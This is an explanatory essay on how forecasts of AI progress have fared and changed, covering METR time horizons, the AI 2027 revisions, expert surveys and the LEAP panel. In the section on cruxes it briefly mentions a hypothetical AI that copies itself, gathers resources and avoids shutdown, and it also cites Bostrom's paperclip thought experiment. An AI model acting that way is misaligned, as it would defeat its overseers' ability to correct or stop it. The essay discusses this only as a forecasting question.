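The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied together, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from better language models. If the results count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

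The superforecasters' predictions were poor partly because they had missed recent news. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently unaware that Minerva had just scored 50%. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about that result. Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse, based on conversations with colleagues. He thought they improved when they had to write down numbers and could win money for accuracy, though experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

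The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Their mistakes about AI therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

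Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many questions suited such rules because they concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters have since done better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results.

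Participants who were more accurate about the near future were about as worried about the distant future as the others. The results therefore give some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress over a few years, but very little evidence about which group is right about 2100.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not argued seriously enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, 11 sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

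The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

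The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The expected effect was small because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, although they said it would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

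Timelines explain much of the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more about what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

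Another crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants mostly saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, although some might just want to agree with their friends. But if everyone on one side waits for the others to change their minds first, the group could respond late to evidence that each member already has, much like the students in the smoke-filled room.

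### Engineering and philosophy

The concerned participants were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. *More is different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) had described a similar split among AI safety researchers. The Engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. The Philosophy approach uses thought experiments to consider what a far more advanced system would be like. In one by Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

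Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side and came to think it neglected Philosophy. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, he argues that making a system larger can give it new kinds of ability, sometimes suddenly. Machine learning is itself an example. People had discussed it since the 1950s, but it became the main approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. A forecaster who extrapolates from the scores of existing systems will miss changes like this.

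One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from the history of engineering, and that he had given no case in which philosophers predicted such a change better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had strengths. He thought machine-learning researchers typically gave Philosophy about 5% of the weight, and suggested giving it closer to half.

The objection is a good one when it comes to dates. A thought experiment can suggest what an advanced AI might do, but it can't show whether a MATH score of 50% will come in 2022 or 2025. Steinhardt made his successful forecast for 2023 by listing specific improvements and estimating their size, which is engineering. Philosophy is more useful for deciding what to measure and for remembering that a trend may stop being a good guide.

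### Believing something before seeing it

Many people who had not been worried about AI became worried after using ChatGPT or GPT-4. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on the danger for Open Philanthropy, noticed the change in himself and thought it was partly a mistake. The danger suddenly felt real to him when he tried one of the new models, but in May 2023 he wrote that they should not have surprised him much, because he had known for years that language models were improving quickly.

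Carlsmith compares this to young men who sign up for a war. They may sincerely say that they expect to see friends die, but be shaken when it happens because they had believed it only in the abstract. He argues that if people can tell in advance that seeing a powerful AI will alarm them, they should take account of this now.

He gives an example. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

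0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If they say 10% today because the danger feels remote, they break the rule that their current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later.

Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that AI with the relevant advanced abilities would be possible by 2070, and a 5% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the AI is built (5 ÷ 65). When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

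The rule still allows people to become predictably more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. There is an 80% chance that they will pass no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one, which would reduce it to zero, so the average is still 8%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, and can expect to grow a little more worried as AGI gets closer.

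Someone who gives a claim a probability of p should give at most a 1/k chance that their belief will ever rise to k times p, because otherwise the average of their future beliefs would be higher than p. For example, a person at 1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

A closely related limit makes it possible to check a particular change of mind. For any claim H and any event E,

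P(H | E) = P(H and E) ÷ P(E) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(E)

so an event that someone thought 80% likely can multiply any of their beliefs by at most 1.25. Cotra, for example, had given an 80% chance that deep learning would keep improving with scale. Seeing this happen could raise her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to no more than 19%. The rest of her move to 35% needed other reasons. The forecasters who had thought a score like Minerva's less than 5% likely had room for a far bigger change.

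By this test, ChatGPT should have changed well-informed people's forecasts less than newcomers'. Programmers had been able to use similar OpenAI models for months, so anyone who had followed those models learned little from ChatGPT about what the technology could do. For most other people it was new evidence that could reasonably change their minds a lot. Many of them changed their forecasts in the same direction, which is consistent with the rule because they were all reacting to the same surprise.

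Carlsmith's argument is weakest where it relies on how people will feel later. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this and calls it a matter of judgment. He trusts his future self because that person will have seen more. He also points out that seeing a thing can make it less frightening, since a machine that passes a coding interview may seem ordinary to someone sitting at home. Such feelings are useful when they draw attention to evidence a person has been ignoring, but they are not further evidence about when AGI will arrive.

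The rule applies to people whose earlier beliefs were well thought out. Someone who discovers that their old estimate was careless should change it at once, as Carlsmith did, rather than keep it to look consistent.

### Hinton and Bengio

The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had the best-known changes of mind in 2023. In 2015 Hinton told *The New Yorker* that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. That month he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

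Hinton was impressed that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny. He also noted that language models had at most about a trillion connections, while the brain has about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. Perhaps, then, its way of learning was better than the brain's. If thousands of copies of a model each learn something different, they can also share it all almost immediately, which people can't do.

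The joke was a new observation, but much of the rest was not. Hinton had known for decades that identical networks can share what they learn, and he seems to have given this more weight once he saw what the models could do, as Carlsmith describes. The comparison with the brain is also weaker than it sounds. A language model reads vastly more text than a person could in a lifetime, so knowing more doesn't show that it learns better.

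Bengio's dates shifted similarly. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote soon afterwards that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that progress had sped up unexpectedly. In June he gave a 95% chance that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He had known the arguments about danger for much longer, and had debated them publicly with other researchers in 2019, but in 2023 he mainly changed his view of how soon they might matter.

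Both men were probably sincere, but that doesn't make them good forecasters. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun saw the same language models and continued to argue that they would not lead to human-level AI, so the evidence available in 2023 was not enough to convince everyone with their background.

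Hinton's and Bengio's announcements influenced other people, and Carlsmith counts experts signing letters or quitting their jobs as evidence in its own right. But Hinton changed his forecast partly in response to systems like GPT-4, so someone who had already changed theirs after using GPT-4 should have been careful about changing it again because of him. Nobody has measured how much of the change in AI researchers' forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys came from the models and how much came from Hinton and Bengio.

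### Why science is slower than a good reasoner

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) argues that institutions waited for more proof, even if some people could see what was coming, because science is supposed to be slower than a good individual reasoner. She compares it to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even if they are real evidence, because its rules have to work for everyone. Scientists are likewise expected to run experiments that other people can repeat, publish their plans in advance and have their work reviewed by other experts. These rules exclude useful information, but they let people who started with very different beliefs agree on a result. They also protect against bias without anyone having to judge whether a particular scientist is honest.

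The drawback is that this can be slow. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity. According to Cotra, scientists took about another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

Arrhenius is a favourable example because he turned out to be right. Many other bold theories of the 1890s were wrong, and rules loose enough to accept his would have accepted some of those too. His case also shows that a sound argument that something will happen can come with a very poor estimate of when, since he expected carbon dioxide to take about 3,000 years to double.

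Cotra does not want governments to relax their standards in general, because she expects this would lead to bans on vaccines more often than to sensible rules for AI. But she thinks applying the usual standards to AI has a serious chance of getting people killed, because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR, the research organisation where she works, published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because some programmers dropped out and others changed which tasks they submitted. They didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

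She still hopes scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. AI systems produce new evidence every few months, whereas the harm from tobacco took decades to appear. But the evidence also goes out of date quickly. By the time METR published its careful result about programmers, people were already using newer tools.

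## 2025 to mid-2026: forecasting from the length of tasks AI can do

Tests such as MATH help forecasters for only a few years before the best AI systems get nearly every question right. Their scores are also hard to turn into dates, since nobody knows what score would show that AI could take over a company's coding. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure with a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. This measure soon became the main evidence behind several well-known timelines.

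### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates it using 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking the file most likely to contain a password, takes a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and getting a program that tests financial trades to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

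The team timed professionals who averaged about five years' experience, and used its own estimates for 21 tasks. If several people succeeded at a task, the team took the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Each AI then tried each task about eight times.

AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a curve to each system's results:

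chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the system would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is fairly typical, since the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A one-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

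Horizons rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (April 2025). The horizons of the best systems doubled about every seven months, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The estimated doubling time was 212 days in the first version of the paper and 207 days in a later revision, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 systems. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, using METR's old estimates for systems from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, though the old and new figures come from somewhat different sets of systems. The trend became steeper because the estimates fell for older systems (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5),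 partly because of the new tasks. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

### From an hour to a month or a year

When METR published its first results, the best system, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The number of doublings needed to get from one hour to a longer horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the longer horizon in hours. For a work-month of 167 hours, that is about 7.4 doublings.

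| Target | Doublings from one hour | Arrival if each takes seven months | Arrival if each takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months, July 2029 | 30 months, September 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 months, August 2031 | 44 months, November 2028 |

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was also mid-2029. These dates are for a 50% success rate. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), reaching 80% on the same tasks takes about two more doublings, or 14 months.

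The trend gives a date for each length of task, so a forecast also depends on which length the forecaster chooses. Kwa and colleagues chose a month, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each set a threshold for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a stricter milestone than the automated coder (AC). Both forecasters started from the same graph, on which the best system had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, but Jurkovic put the threshold at one and a half months and Lifland at ten years.

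Lifland thought an AI would need to handle real work that takes the best people about six months. He estimated that this was equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks, as METR times people. Ten years is 80 times as long as one and a half months, or 6.3 more doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that both of them used, this difference alone amounts to more than two years of progress. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is nearly 14 doublings, or five years of progress.

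The doublings might also speed up. A person who can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas a two-day task may need skills that a one-day task does not. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on its horizon at all. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance of steady doublings and a 10% chance that they would slow down. In the accelerating case, n doublings take

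4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The total never passes 45 months, however large n becomes, so AI would reach a horizon of any length by the end of 2028. The choice of threshold matters much less in this case, but only because the forecast date now depends mainly on the assumption of acceleration.

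METR's measurements do not settle whether the trend is accelerating. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes of curve fit the data equally well. Its 95% interval for when AI will reach a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 under steady doubling, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one accelerating curve. Thomas Kwa, replying to critics for METR (2026), noted that changing only the acceleration setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2050.

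### Problems with the tasks

During 2025 the best horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite fell between one and four hours. Kwa agreed that the suite had become too small. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

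Kwa argues in defence that the slope matters more than any one system's horizon. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a moderate error in one part of that range barely changes the slope. This is convincing for the seven-month doubling time, which covers six years, but less so for the faster rate since 2024, which depends heavily on long tasks. METR has measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

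Horizons also depend on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve some real problems from METR's own code. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. If the same ratio held for every task, using maintainers' times would shorten every horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, each forecast date would be 16 to 29 months later, though the rate of progress would be the same.

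Another of METR's choices probably makes horizons too short. METR measures a task's length using only successful human attempts, so someone who gives up after six hours does not make the task count as longer. Many people did give up, and when the team calculated the human testers' time horizon in the same way as for AI, it was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this is misleadingly low because their payments encouraged people to abandon hard tasks and move on.

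A more basic worry is that the tasks are too tidy. A program scores them automatically, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and none involves working with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. This supports the trend within software, but not in other kinds of work. METR found that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

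For practical use, the success rate may matter more than the task length. Some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. The reanalysis found that METR overstates even the 80% horizons about tenfold, because its curve doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

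METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In its February 2026 progress report, it described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Longer tasks cost more to write and to time. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether horizons were accelerating.

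### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

In *AI 2027*, a detailed story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a company builds a superhuman coder in 2027 and AI then rapidly takes over AI research. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode) at publication, but his median had moved from 2027 when the group began writing to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Many readers nonetheless took the story to mean that the group expected AGI in 2027.

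The most likely year for an event (the mode) can come long before the median. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each year, next year is the mode, but the median is more than six years away. Lifland's time-horizon model gave 2027 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that making the scenario specific made it less likely to come true but gave people something to examine.

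The table gives the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on after considering evidence from outside their models. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is harder to build than an AC.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
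| December 2025 and January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025, after corrections to the model and METR's trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. Kokotajlo announced his new date in August after talking with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By November he was also saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

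The group released a rebuilt model that December. With Lifland's median settings, and assuming accelerating growth in time horizons in both models, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and an error in its code had exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did allowing for the computing power that experiments need. New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons, added the last year. The later date therefore mostly reflected flaws in the earlier model rather than disappointing AI progress.

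Several newspapers compared the scenario's 2027 with the new model's date and treated the difference as Kokotajlo's change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the first date was a mode and the second came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two or three years. The same post gives both men's earlier medians. Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, which he thought was at least partly because he spent time around people with earlier dates.

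In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier, partly because of new measurements and partly on judgement. Based on METR's new task suite and the latest systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that brings his date forward by about six months, a third of his total change. In February Kwa had simplified the group's model to eight parameters and, according to METR, got a later date for a harder milestone, 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

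By August the group was less willing to rely on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AC. The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI made them twice as fast and that an AC would make them 20 times as fast. The speed-up factor minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which at five months each would take 21 months, so an AC would arrive in May 2028.

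The threshold matters less with this method. Raising it from a speed-up of 20 times to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. But the current speed-up is harder to measure than a time horizon. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, while Anthropic staff reported an average of 4. The same calculation gives 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

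The combined forecasts, which also used company revenue, moved by only six to eight months. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model and talked regularly, but they still disagreed widely about how late an AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that one would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

### Greenblatt's change of mind after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI progress might be extremely fast that year. AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, and he thought horizons might reach eight hours by the summer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run trend but slower than the pace he had thought possible.

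In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt therefore lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. For AI to reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected automating research engineering to take around two more years, and automating the rest of AI research to take longer still.

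Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% implies that he treated the evidence as nearly twice as likely if the milestone would not arrive by 2029 as if it would. This update is moderate, and it is consistent because a leap in 2025 would have raised his estimate. Steady progress also made him more confident in the long-run trend, which partly offset the change in his estimate for 2033. One reader suggested that he was overreacting to a single system that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible, but he had also considered the doubling time across the year's other releases.

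His forecast reversed direction within months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a probability of just under 30% for the end of 2028. New systems had beaten his expectations several times, and some had completed software projects that would have taken a person months. On these projects, the AI could write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passed. Greenblatt had expected horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought they were about twenty times as long. He did not expect this to carry over fully to AI research, where experiments are expensive and AI still shows poor judgement about which ideas to pursue.

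### Being able to do the work and getting it adopted

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI would transform the economy over decades. They distinguished four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, turning them into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas such as medicine.

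Narayanan and Kapoor also distrusted test results as a guide to usefulness, since a lawyer's work differs from answering bar exam questions. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

One reply is that software can spread much faster than electric motors did. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. But programmers are unusually willing to try new software and can test its output quickly, so coding tools are close to the easiest case for adoption.

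Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argues that large companies had not reorganised around language models because it is hard to get humanlike work out of them, rather than because managers were too set in their ways. If so, the slow adoption of 2025 is weak evidence of how quickly a more capable AI would spread. Companies already know how to take on a new employee, so an AI that could learn a job as a person does would require far less reorganisation than electricity did.

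Adoption across the economy matters less for the AI Futures Project's milestones. Only the company that builds an AC needs to use it, so an AC could arrive in 2028 even if the rest of the economy changed slowly over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The two sides disagree more directly about what happens after that. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs real-world experience to keep improving, and can gain it only as fast as people adopt AI. The AI Futures Project thinks a company could make much of the remaining progress through its own experiments.

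Time horizons can't settle that dispute, because they don't translate directly into work saved, even inside an AI company. Kwa points out that an AI with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but each remaining failure would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Measuring the saving requires recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.

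Revenue reflects both what AI can do and how much people use it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' annual revenue was about $20 billion and growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group admits there is something silly about this extrapolation, since every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

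If companies have been slow to adopt AI mainly because it is not yet good enough, they should start using it for much more of their work as its reliability improves. If the main obstacle is the need to reorganise work, adoption should stay slow even where AI already does the work well, and the length of tasks AI can do could keep doubling for years without much effect on employment.

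## 2026: how the forecasts compared with events

By late 2026 many short-range AI forecasts had come due. A large share came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people every month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

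### How the panel works

The institute invited experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at AI companies and think tanks. It pays them $2,000 a year for completing every survey and gives prizes for accuracy. Each survey has five or six questions, with written rules for deciding the outcome. If the answer is a quantity, panelists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. If their forecasts are well calibrated, the result should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles only about half the time.

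People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those the institute invited but 28% of respondents. Staff at the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for any difference in views between the few company staff who answered and their colleagues who didn't.

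In an early result, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best people in most fields. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, should answer 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%, not 40%.

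### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In April and May 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale runs from 5 (a minor commercial success) to 10 (an event like the rise of humans), with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

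| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some individuals' forecasts changed by much more than these small rises. Among people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a panel can help separate real changes of mind from noise, but two rounds are not enough. In a third round, people who had really changed their minds should stay near their new answer, while those who had answered carelessly would tend to move back towards their earlier one.

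The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups had seen the same AI progress, but the institute also publishes each group's forecasts, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts after seeing their forecasts. The Delphi method, a survey technique described by Sarma and colleagues, deliberately encourages this by showing participants each other's anonymous answers and letting them revise their own. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that forecast independently.

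The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, but there was no earlier figure for comparison. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

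The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and moves the date at which the probability reaches 50% to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. A panel could also take years to agree that AGI had arrived, so the system might come earlier than these dates suggest.

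### Forecasts and results

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Some of the forecasts were his own, because he had joined LEAP in August 2025. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath has original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro has hard programming problems.

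| Question | Median forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US working hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |
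| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI progress had beaten these forecasts or was on course to, but some misses matter more than others. The FrontierMath score for 2025 was within the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. The forecast for 2030 was much further off. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI reached 94% more than four years before then.

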